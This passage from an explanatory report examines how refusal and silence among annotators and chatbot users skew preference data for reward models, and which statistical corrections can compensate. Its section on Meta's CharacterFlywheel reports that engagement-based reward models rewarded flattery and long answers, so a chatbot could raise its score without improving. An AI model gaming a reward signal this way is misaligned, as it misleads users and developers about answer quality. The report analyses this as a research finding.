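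Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of the person who made choice *i*. In the objector example, the weighted choices are 264 for X and 216 for Y, so the best-fitting score gap is ln(264 ÷ 216) = +0.20 instead of −0.15. With the earlier training settings (*β* = 0.1 and an even start), the chatbot would give X 88% of the time instead of 18%. DPO can use the same weights because it trains on the same pairs.

One weight per person isn't enough if some people label far more than others, as they did in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Dividing each person's weight by the number of choices they made stops those who labeled the most from dominating the results.

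Skipping causes a similar problem. Suppose half of the participating objectors skip the assisted-dying pair but label everything else. They still count as participants, so each participating objector's weight stays at 2.4, and support for X on that pair falls from 55% to 48.8%. To correct this, the company would have to calculate a separate weight for that pair, which would be 4.8 for each objector who judged it.

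Many pairs have only a few annotators. If three randomly chosen participants judge each pair, two-thirds of pairs have no objector among their annotators, and so no objector's choice to weight more heavily. For those pairs, weighting can work only through patterns that the reward model learns from similar pairs.

Researchers already use participation-style weights in preference models, but mainly to correct for which items people see. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) uses inverse-probability weights in the same kind of pairwise formula to predict wine purchases. The weights correct for customers being more likely to come across popular wines, but not for some kinds of customer being missing from the data.

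*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem a little closer to refusal. The researchers train reward models on signals such as whether a user copied an answer. Because a user may like an answer without copying it, they estimate separately how likely the user was to like the answer and how likely the user was to act on it. Both estimates depend only on the prompt and the answer, so the method can't detect whether some kinds of people give less feedback than others. The missing feedback in the study was also simulated, not observed.

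### Copying under-represented annotators

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested weighting to correct for unrepresentative annotators. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from under-represented groups until the training data match the population.

The test started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. The researchers imagined a population split evenly between type A people, who are less likely to flag a tweet, and type B people, who are more likely to. Each type's chance of flagging a tweet differed from the real annotators' rate by 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the version of the test.

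A representative dataset had six simulated labels of each type for every tweet. To imitate an unrepresentative pool, the researchers deleted three of the type B labels, leaving six type A and three type B. Type A was now two-thirds of the pool but half of the population, so its weight was 0.75, and type B's was 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so PAIR keeps each type A label once and includes each type B label twice. The dataset then has six labels of each type again, but by the approximation above it contains only as much information as eight labels. The company could do the same by including each objector's choices three times and everyone else's once.

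The researchers trained classifiers to estimate the probability that a tweet is offensive. They then measured calibration, which is how closely those probabilities matched the share of real annotators who had flagged each tweet. When the labels were unrepresentative, calibration worsened as the two types moved further apart, but with PAIR it stayed about as good as with the representative dataset.

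Yes-or-no accuracy hardly differed between the datasets, because a classifier labels a tweet offensive whether it puts the probability at 70% or 80%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the harm from the unrepresentative pool and the benefit of PAIR.

Annotators had applied the hate-speech label only 16.7% of the time, and PAIR did not improve calibration for it on the full set of tweets. When the types differed moderately from the real annotators, even the unbalanced datasets produced better calibration than the representative one, which suggests that the measure was unreliable for such a rare label. PAIR looked more promising on tweets that 40% to 60% of annotators had flagged. This matters for preference data because a missing group can most easily change which answer wins when annotators are closely divided.

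The test shows what weighting can do under ideal conditions. The two types of annotators were the only source of skew, and the researchers knew every annotator's type and how common each type was. They also trained classifiers, not reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether PAIR would change a chatbot's answers.

### Weighting real preference data

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* weighted the choices of 1,394 people in PRISM. The researchers set up a lottery to select panels of 145 people that would roughly match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They weighted each person's choices by that person's chance of being selected for a panel, divided by the number of comparisons the person made. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on the weighted choices.

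An AI judge compared the trained models' answers to 3,000 questions based on the principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*. The model trained on the weighted data beat one trained on the unweighted data 52.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Some of this small gain may have come from limiting the influence of the busiest participants.

A model trained only on the choices of one panel from the lottery did better, beating the unweighted model 61.8% of the time. Representativeness alone can't easily explain this, because the paper proves that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw. The researchers may have drawn an unusually good panel, or repeated training on a tenth of the data may have affected the result. When they shortened the panel model's training so that it changed by a similar amount overall, it kept most of its lead.

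The comparison is also a limited test of how well weighting represents Americans. Only 56 of the 145 people on the panel were in the US part of PRISM. The principles used to judge the models came from people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, so they also left out most people with no interest in the technology.

### How much bias weighting removes in surveys

The best evidence on real samples comes from opt-in surveys, whose respondents sign themselves up, much as crowdworkers do. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, used more than 30,000 interviews from three companies. It compared the results with figures from high-quality government surveys on 24 questions, such as whether people had voted, smoked or owned a tablet.

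Before weighting, the results were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. The best adjustment reduced this to 6.0 points, removing only about 30% of the bias. If weighting removed the same share of the bias in the objector example, support for X would rise from 46.25% to 48.9%, and Y would still win.

The researchers tried three main methods, alone and in combination. *Raking* adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. *Matching* pairs each member of a representative sample with the most similar respondent and discards the other respondents. The third method, *inverse-probability weighting*, used a machine-learning model to estimate the probabilities.

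The choice of characteristics mattered more than the choice of method, since no method beat raking, the simplest, by more than 0.3 points. Raking on age, sex, education, race and region reduced the average error to 7.7 points, and adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6.3. The added characteristics helped most when they were closely related to the question. On voting and contact with officials, errors averaged 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weighting removed 2.9 points, while the full set of characteristics removed 11.7. On personal finances, adding the political characteristics made the results slightly worse.

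This pattern arises because all the methods match respondents to the population on the same list of characteristics, and none can use information that isn't on the list. A more sophisticated algorithm may detect a shortage of young rural graduates, but it can't detect missing objectors if nobody asked about objections. More interviews don't help either. With raking on the full set, the average error was 6.3 points with either 2,000 or 8,000 interviews.

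Adding political characteristics to the raking also changed Mercer and colleagues' results on opinions. Support for the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46%. The same shift in a preference dataset would reverse which of two answers scored higher. But no official record shows what the public really thought of the law, or which chatbot answers people really prefer, so these estimates can't be checked the way a voting rate can.

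Later comparisons also found that weighting leaves much of the error in place. Pew Research Center surveyed 29,937 Americans in 2021 for *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* and applied the same weighting to six samples. On 28 questions, the three opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 points, while the other three, recruited from random samples of addresses, were off by 2.6. In Germany, Rohr and co-authors found that adjustment made opt-in surveys only somewhat more accurate. The improvement also depends on the sample. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys* found that weighting reduced errors by 10% in Google's surveys and 24% in Pew's.

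Some of the remaining error comes from inaccurate answers rather than from who is missing. In the 2021 opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the address-based panels. Pew Research Center attributes much of the error to such "bogus respondents". *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that standard adjustments assume accurate answers. Weighting can make the error worse if careless respondents claim to belong to groups that are scarce in the sample, because their answers then count for more. The rate of suspicious "yes" answers was 15% among people who gave their age as under 30 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic.

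These studies mostly measured facts about people's lives, so their percentages may not apply to preferences between chatbot answers. They still give good reason to doubt that matching annotators to census demographics is enough.

### Weighting on attitudes to AI

Eckman and colleagues advise developers to look for characteristics that affect both people's willingness to label and the labels they give. Attitudes to AI are an obvious candidate. The German pilot study found that people unwilling to join a panel with AI had less favourable views of it, and those views could plausibly affect which chatbot answers people prefer.

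No census records attitudes to AI, so a company would need population figures from a survey. Mercer and colleagues did this for party, ideology and religion, taking their figures from high-quality surveys because no government survey measures them. Before its annotators start labelling, a company could ask them questions from a national survey about AI, word for word, then weight the annotators so that their answers match the national results.

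Errors in the survey would carry over into the weights. Opponents of AI may also avoid surveys about it, and even good surveys miss some kinds of people. The three address-based panels in the 2021 comparison overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, even though they were weighted for volunteering and voter registration.

In the objector example, suppose a survey found that 25% of adults object when the true share is 30%. Weighted support for X would be 52.5%, and the chatbot would give X 73% of the time instead of 88%. If the survey estimate were below 20%, Y would win despite the weighting.

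The survey figures can also go out of date or depend on the question's wording, as *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) warns about surveys used to adjust language models. Both problems seem likely with AI, because it is changing quickly and the term covers many different things. In the moralization studies, opposition varied widely between uses of AI, so a question about "AI" in general might be a poor basis for weighting judgements about a medical chatbot. Annotators may also hide their opposition from a company that pays them to train AI.

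Sometimes the company would have too few annotators from the group it wants to count more heavily. People who never use chatbots, for example, are rare on Prolific. Suppose they make up 25 of 500 annotators. Weighting them up to 51%, their share of US adults in Pew's survey, would give each one about 20 times the influence of a chatbot user, and the 500 annotators would provide only as much information as 92 equally weighted ones. Those 25 people have also joined an online platform and agreed to judge chatbot answers, so they may have little in common with most non-users.

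The same problem could arise with objectors. The weight of 2.4 works because 90% of objectors prefer X, both among those who take part and among those who refuse. If only 70% of the participating objectors preferred X, weighted support for X would be 49%, because the weight would not correct for the difference in values between the two groups.

### Correcting for reluctance before anyone answers

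A company can also allow for reluctance when it chooses its annotators. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a public question and make recommendations, have a similar problem. They invite people at random, but typically only 2% to 5% agree to take part, and the volunteers don't resemble the public. Organisers usually select a panel from these volunteers using quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. But a panel can meet its quotas for women and for young people and still include hardly any young women.

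*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applies the principle behind inverse-probability weights to sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lottery. Each volunteer's chance of selection is proportional to 1 divided by the estimated probability that someone like them would volunteer. If one person has a 1% chance of volunteering and another has a 3% chance, the first is three times as likely to be picked once both have volunteered, so everyone invited has the same overall chance of joining the panel. The algorithm also keeps the number of people from each group close to its share of the population.

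The volunteering probabilities are hard to estimate because organisers know nothing about the people who ignored the letter. The researchers compared 1,715 volunteers for Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 assembly on climate policy, with 1,915 UK residents from the European Social Survey. That survey doesn't show who would have volunteered, but it does show how common each characteristic is. From the number of letters sent, they estimated that 2.9% of the people invited had volunteered. They then fitted this formula:

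$$q = b_0 \times b_{\text{age}} \times b_{\text{education}} \times b_{\text{gender}} \times \cdots$$

Here *q* is a person's probability of volunteering and *b*₀ is a baseline, estimated at 8.8%. Each other factor lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the probability according to one characteristic. For example, the factor for people with little education was much lower than the factor for people with a lot. The lowest estimate of *q* for any volunteer was 0.78%.

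The method assumes that everyone has some chance of volunteering, that this chance depends only on the listed characteristics, and that each characteristic gives people a separate reason to stay away. Organisers also have to invite enough people to get volunteers from every group.

With these estimates, the lottery gave every group an expected number of seats within one seat of its fair share of the 110-seat panel, though a group could be up to five seats off in any single panel. The researchers also simulated 100,000 rounds of volunteering from an artificial population of 60 million. Under the lottery, everyone had nearly the same chance of reaching the panel, whereas under the organisers' existing algorithm some people had less than half of a fair chance and others had 1.3 times as much. But the simulation treated the estimated probabilities as true, so it didn't test whether the estimates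 were accurate.

The main analysis left out concern about climate change, the characteristic most relevant to moral refusal. Only four volunteers were "not at all concerned", although that group's fair share of the panel was 6.5 seats. By a rough calculation, one in 900 unconcerned people volunteered, compared with one in 35 people overall. When Flanigan and colleagues included climate concern, the lottery almost never had a suitable pool to draw from, but it worked in a simulation with far more invitations. No selection rule can fill seats with people who didn't volunteer, and people who reject the purpose of an assembly, or of a labelling job, may be the hardest to recruit.

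If there are enough volunteers, choosing annotators in advance yields more information from the same number of people than weighting their answers afterward. Objectors are 12.5% of those willing to take part, so the company would need about 2,400 volunteers to get 1,000 annotators including 300 objectors. It would have to ask all 2,400 a few questions, but it would pay only 1,000 to label. Their choices would need no weights, so they would provide the full information of 1,000 people instead of 781.

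But selecting people by their attitudes gives them a reason to lie. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) judges selection methods partly by how much a volunteer can gain from misreporting. The temptation may be greater in paid labelling, where some crowdworkers would claim to object if objectors were three times as likely as others to get the job.

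## Correcting for refusal that depends on the values themselves

Weighting doesn't fully correct the skew if the objectors who take part hold milder views than those who refuse, which is likely if the strongest objections lead people to refuse. For example, if 70% of participating objectors prefer X, compared with 95% of those who refuse, giving the participants more weight still produces an estimate of 70% for all objectors, which is too low.

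| Per 1,000 adults | Number | Prefer X |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors who take part | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Objectors who refuse | 240 | 228 (95%) |
| Others who take part | 420 | 168 (40%) |
| Others who refuse | 280 | 112 (40%) |

Support for X is still 55% in the whole population and 90% among all objectors, but only 43.75% among participants. The weights of 2.4 and 0.8 raise the participants' figure only to 49%, so Y still wins. At the earlier training settings, the chatbot would give X 40% of the time, instead of the 88% it would reach if trained on the whole population's preferences.

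To correct the remaining error, the company needs either some information about the people who refused or an assumption about how they differ from participants.

### The price of assuming nothing

The most cautious approach is to work out the full range of results the missing people could produce. In the original objector example, 222 of every 1,000 adults took part and chose X, while 520 did not take part. Support for X is therefore between 22%, if none of the 520 prefer it, and 74%, if all of them do. The economist Charles Manski described such worst-case bounds in 1989, and they hold whatever people's reasons for refusing.

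The bounds are rarely narrow enough to settle a close question. The gap between them always equals the nonresponse rate, here 52 points, however many people the company invites. If 46.25% of participants chose X, as in the example, more than 93% of adults would have to take part for the bounds to show that Y had won.

The same arithmetic gives a more useful figure, the tipping point. X wins if more than 53.5% of the missing people prefer it, about 7 points above its support among participants. The company can't tell from its data whether that many do (in the example, 63% do), but it can judge how different the missing people would have to be from participants to change the result.

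### Modelling participation and preference together

Selection models, such as Berinsky's pair of linked equations, give a single estimate instead of a range. James Heckman, another economist, developed the best-known version in the 1970s. For a choice between two answers, it can take this form:

$$\text{takes part if } a + bz + v > 0, \qquad \text{prefers X if } c + w > 0$$

Here *z* is something that affects participation, such as pay, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers to estimate. The term *v* is a person's unmeasured willingness to take part, and *w* is their unmeasured leaning towards X. The model assumes both follow bell curves and estimates the correlation between them. If the correlation is zero, refusal is ignorable, and if it is negative, more reluctant people tend to lean more towards X.

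Suppose everyone gets the same pay, so *z* drops out. The company then observes only two numbers, the 48% who took part and the 46.25% of participants who chose X, but it must estimate three: *a*, *c* and the correlation. Different correlations therefore fit the data perfectly, including 0, which implies that 46.25% of the population prefers X, and −0.26, which implies 55%.

Economists fill this gap with an *instrument*, something that affects whether people take part but not how they would answer. Age is a poor instrument because it may affect views on assisted dying. Pay is a better one if the company sets each person's offer at random, because the groups offered different amounts will then hold similar views on average.

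Suppose 480 of every 1,000 adults take part at ordinary pay, and 222 of them prefer X. At higher pay, 580 take part and 278 prefer X. If higher pay puts nobody off, the extra 100 people include 56 who prefer X. If all adults are ranked from most to least willing to take part, the ordinary-pay participants are the first 48%, so their average position is the 24th percentile, and that of the extra people is the 53rd. Support for X rises from 46.25% to 56% between these points. A straight line through them gives 55% at the 50th percentile, which is also the line's average for the whole population.

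The straight-line method gives the right answer here only because the trend continues among the least willing people. In an earlier version of the objector example, higher pay raised participation among the others from 60% to 90% but left it at 20% among objectors. The extra participants include no objectors, and only 40% of them prefer X. The method then estimates support in the whole population at 41.5%, which is further from the true 55% than the uncorrected figure.

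### A Norwegian test with known answers

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested these methods on real non-participants. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. It sent 92% of them an online version, which 47.4% completed. Each person had a randomly assigned 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for finishing. Participation was 45.7% with no chance of a prize, 47.5% with a 1% or 5% chance and 51.6% with a 7% or 10% chance.

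The researchers could also use official records to look up the jobs and earnings of everyone invited, including people who ignored the survey. Average monthly earnings before the lockdown were $3,096 in the population. The average among participants was 18% higher than that when no prize was offered and 30% higher when there was a high chance of winning one, so the prize made the sample less representative even though it raised the response rate.

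About 32% of the people who took part because of the prize had been furloughed or become unemployed, compared with 3.4% of those who would have taken part anyway. The 32% has a margin of error of about 20 points, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The two groups did not differ detectably in age, gender, immigrant status or schooling, which helps explain why weighting on these characteristics did not remove the bias. In the high-chance group, weighting increased the error in estimated job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 points.

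Researchers can also use random incentives to test for bias without official records. If refusal were unrelated to the answers, participants offered different incentives would give the same answers on average. In Norway, 10.4% of participants with a high chance of a prize had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 7.5% of those with no chance of one. A company could vary annotators' pay in the same way, but it might need many people. In the straight-line example, support for X is only 1.7 points higher at the higher pay, so the company would need about 14,000 participants at each pay level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pooling many pairs, for instance by measuring how often people choose the more cautious answer, would reduce that number.

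The test also assumes that pay does not change people's answers. This was reasonable in Norway, where 98% of answers about unemployment benefits matched official records, with little difference between prize levels. But better-paid annotators might read chatbot responses more carefully, so a difference between pay groups could reflect effort instead of who took part.

Random incentives were much less successful at correcting the bias. The table shows estimates of the share of Norwegians who had a job before the lockdown. The true share was 57%.

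| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Participants, uncorrected | 65% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds using the random incentives | 34% to 83% |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 77% |
| Heckman's model | 83% |

Heckman's model was off by 26 points, about three times the error of the uncorrected figure. Straight-line extrapolation also made the estimate worse. Both methods used a valid instrument, but they assumed the wrong trend among people who had refused to take part whatever the prize.

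### Two kinds of non-participant

Dutz and colleagues argue that the trend was wrong because some nonparticipants had seen the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others had never seen it. The prize brought in some of the first group, who had high earnings, while a late reminder brought in some of the second, who earned less than people who had answered early.

In a rough calculation from the published figures, the choice between prizes and reminders greatly changes the estimate. A straight line based on the people whom the prize drew in puts average earnings before the lockdown at about $7,000 a month. A line based on those who answered after the reminder gives about $3,070, very close to the true $3,096. The second result may be partly luck, since its margin of error is about $700, and a researcher without the official records would not have known which line to trust.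 *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) presents a method that extrapolates from early and late responders and does not need random payments. How well it works depends on whether people who never respond resemble late responders more than early ones.

Dutz and colleagues allowed for both kinds of non-participant with a model in which people differ in how easily incentives persuade them and in when, if ever, they see an invitation. They had to assume that 40% of the sample never saw one, a figure they chose with Statistics Norway's survey researchers, and that seeing the invitation was unrelated to how people respond to incentives. One version of the model produced ranges that contained the true value for five of six measures of earnings and employment. The ranges from the comparable model with one kind of non-participant contained none of the six.

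A version with stricter assumptions gave narrower ranges but was less reliable. It put earnings after the lockdown between $2,342 and $3,546, which includes the true $2,981. For earnings before the lockdown, it gave $4,171 to $4,376, which is further from the true figure than the participants' uncorrected average of $3,795. The researchers also designed the model after seeing why others had failed on this survey, so it needs testing on another survey.

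There is some evidence that the problem also occurs outside Norway. In *Selection Bias in Voluntary Random Testing*, Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues (2023) examined a COVID-19 antibody study whose participants came from neighbourhoods with lower infection risk. As in Norway, existing corrections gave wide bounds or wrong estimates, and the data suggested two kinds of non-participant with opposite patterns.

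Labelling jobs probably also have both kinds of nonparticipant. One crowdworker never notices the assisted-dying job, and another reads the description and closes the page. If the platform records who opened the description, the company can tell the two apart directly, whereas Dutz and colleagues had to assume how many people never saw the invitation.

### Going back to people who refused

A more direct solution is to ask refusers again, in a way they are more likely to accept. Researchers have proposed this since at least 1946. If everyone in a random sample of the missing people answers, the correction is simple:

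$$\text{estimate} = f\,\bar Y_r + (1-f)\,\bar Y_{\text{follow-up}}$$

As before, *f* is the share who took part the first time and $\bar Y_r$ is their average answer. In the example with firmer refusers, 43.75% of participants and 65.4% of the missing people prefer X. Weighting these figures by 0.48 and 0.52 gives the true 55%.

Vandenplas, Joye and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying pertinent variables for non-response follow-up surveys*, describe follow-ups to four Swiss surveys conducted between 2006 and 2011. The original surveys were face-to-face interviews lasting over an hour, with response rates of 45% to 54%. Afterwards, the survey teams posted non-respondents a two-page questionnaire with 10 Swiss francs enclosed, then phoned those who hadn't returned it. Between 46% and 56% of the people sent the questionnaire answered it. Interviewers had already reached most of them during the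 original survey. In the 2006 survey, 714 of the 759 who answered the follow-up had originally refused.

After the follow-up, the teams had at least a few answers from 71% to 74% of the eligible people, so the worst-case bounds are still 26 to 29 points wide. The people who refuse twice may also be the most unusual. Suppose the company's follow-up gets answers from half of the missing non-objectors but only a fifth of the missing objectors. Among those who answer, 54% prefer X, and the corrected estimate is 49%, no better than weighting alone. Weighting the follow-up answers by who objects would restore the 55%, but only if the objectors who answer resemble those who refuse again.

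A follow-up can also change how people answer, because it reaches them later and by a different method. To check this, the Swiss teams sent the short questionnaire to 200 or 300 people who had already done the full interview and compared the two sets of answers. Vandenplas and colleagues found that attitudes such as trust help explain refusal more than facts such as education do, but are harder to measure consistently when the method changes. They recommend asking about both, including work status, living alone, interest in politics and trust in institutions.

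A company could ask people who declined its forty-pair job to judge just three pairs, with payment in advance. This might persuade someone who was too busy, but a person who thinks it is wrong to help train a chatbot would object to three pairs as much as to forty. The company could promise to use the answers only to measure bias. It would then learn how skewed its data are, but it could not use those answers to correct the reward model without breaking its promise.

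### Chatbot users who never press a button

Chatbot users who never rate an answer are the largest silent group. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% of interactions in deployed systems. At 5%, worst-case bounds on the share of satisfied users would be 95 percentage points wide.

Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also unrepresentative, because dissatisfied users are generally more likely to respond. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 30 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Each row below fits those counts.

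| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who press | Dissatisfied users who press |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 43% | 7% | 7% |
| 60% | 5% | 10% |
| 75% | 4% | 16% |

As with the selection model, there are three unknowns and only two observed numbers. The missing information is *κ*, how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to press a button as satisfied ones. With it, the company can work out *q*, the share of users who are satisfied, from the numbers of thumbs-up (*U*) and thumbs-down (*D*):

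$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{U}{D} \times \kappa$$

If *κ* is 2, the odds are 30/40 × 2 = 1.5, so 60% of users are satisfied.

Morandi and Viswanathan use a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and revises it in light of the data. They assume that roughly 7% of satisfied users press a button and that *κ* is roughly 2.5, with wide ranges around both. Their method sorts conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction for each topic, and averages the estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations.

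A test of the method used 10,232 chatbot answers, with ratings by GPT-4 standing in for users' opinions. GPT-4 rated 62.5% of the answers as good. In simulated feedback where dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, only 26% of ratings were positive. From that feedback, the method estimated that 55% of the answers were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Versions without the prior knowledge of response rates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. Across maximum ratios from 1 to 30, the full method's error stayed between 4 and 13 points.

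The method's success depended on a good starting guess for *κ*. It assumed 2.5, close to the simulation's typical value of about 3. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points to 12.5.

A company can't easily get a good guess at *κ* from its own ratings either. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of users are satisfied, which makes *κ* roughly thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up, but the formula then gives 50% satisfaction whatever the counts are. The full method can move away from 50% because it uses wide ranges and differences between topics, but the shortcut adds no information about overall satisfaction. A better source would be a random sample of conversations in which the company asks every user for a rating and keeps asking until most respond.

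### Learning from answers that nobody copied

Wang and colleagues, whose work on copied answers appeared in the discussion of weighting, try to train a reward model directly on silence. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and tend to act on answers of that kind. Users therefore fall into four hidden groups, depending on whether they like the answer and whether they would act on it. Only those who like it and would act on it copy it, and the other three groups are silent.

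Training repeats three steps. First, one model estimates the chance that a user likes an answer, *y*, and another estimates the chance that a user would act, *t*. Second, the method uses these estimates to divide each silent case among the three silent groups. The probability that a silent user liked the answer is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

Third, both models adjust to fit the divided cases. If *y* is 0.6 and *t* is 0.5, the preference model treats an uncopied answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked. If *t* is 0.9, it treats the answer as 13% liked, because most people who liked it would have copied it. If *t* is 0.05, the figure is 59%, so not copying is almost no evidence of dislike.

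Wang and colleagues prove that the preference model's loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. But this condition is very hard to meet, because those probabilities depend on the preferences that the method is meant to estimate. The copying rate gives only *y* times *t*. If people copy 30% of the answers of some kind, they might like 60% of them and copy half of those, or like 50% and copy 60% of those. The method's formulas also treat *y* and *t* symmetrically, so swapping the two would fit the copying data equally well, and information from outside the data is needed to tell which is which.

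The proof also assumes that people who like a given answer are as likely to act as people who dislike it. Someone with a moral objection might break this assumption by closing the conversation as soon as an offensive answer appears.

To test ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with known ratings, classed each answer as liked or disliked, and hid some of the labels to imitate silence. ImplicitRM accounted for 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for treating silence as dislike. The best rival methods came within about 5 percentage points of ImplicitRM. Chatbots trained with ImplicitRM's scores also did better on three safety tests than those trained with rival methods.

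Each answer in these tests had a single correct label, so no simulated users disagreed about it. The tests show that the method can recover hidden labels when the silence follows a fairly simple rule, but not that it can recover the views of a silent minority.

### Meta's experience with real user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to use such signals in a real product. The company trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, aiming to make conversations more engaging. It built other models to predict whether a user would continue chatting within ten minutes, react with a heart or thumb, or write feedback.

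The researchers concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct optimisation, because a chatbot could raise its score without giving better answers. They describe four problems:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, so the models rewarded flattery.
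- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the models could score the type of conversation instead of its quality.
- The models relied too heavily on how satisfied a user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two come directly from when people stay silent. ImplicitRM could in principle allow for some kinds of answer getting fewer reactions, but it assumes that every positive reaction shows a real preference, so a thumbs-up for a pleasant goodbye would lead to errors.

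Meta used the predictions of continued chatting and thumbs-up only to help rank candidate answers when choosing training examples. Its main signal was still comparisons by trained annotators. Relying on annotators avoids the problem of users who give no feedback, but annotators can refuse too, so the data still depends on who agrees to label.

The paper's goal was engagement, not agreement with the public's values, and none of the four problems concerns which users react. Meta could have fixed all four and still had a model that reflected the users who choose to react. Even if every user gave feedback, the data would leave out people who never use a chatbot.

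### How well researchers have tested these corrections

The table lists methods tested on real non-participants first and those tested only on simulated non-participation last. Berinsky's analysis of the 1989 New York mayoral race is a second real test of selection models.

| Method | Whose silence | Could researchers check the result? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Norwegians who did not complete a survey | Yes, against official records | Correct but very wide |
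| Random incentives as a test for bias | The same Norwegians | Yes | Detected the bias |
| Selection models | The same Norwegians, and undecided New York voters | Yes | 26 points off for employment in Norway, under 1 point off in New York |
| Model with two kinds of non-participant | The same Norwegians | Yes, but on the survey that inspired it | Often better than simpler models, but not always better than no correction |
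| Follow-up surveys | Swiss people who had not done an interview | Only partly | About half answered |
| Correction for thumbs ratings | Simulated users | Yes | 4 to 13 points off |
| ImplicitRM | Simulated users | Yes | Better than rival methods |

None of these studies tested a correction on people who had refused to compare chatbot answers, or used one to retrain a reward model with the preferences of real refusers.

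Follow-up surveys deserve more attention for preference data than their place in the table suggests. Without official records to check against, a company that relied on a selection model could not tell whether its result was like New York's or Norway's. A follow-up survey would at least give it the actual choices of some people who had refused, which it could compare with the model's predictions for them.
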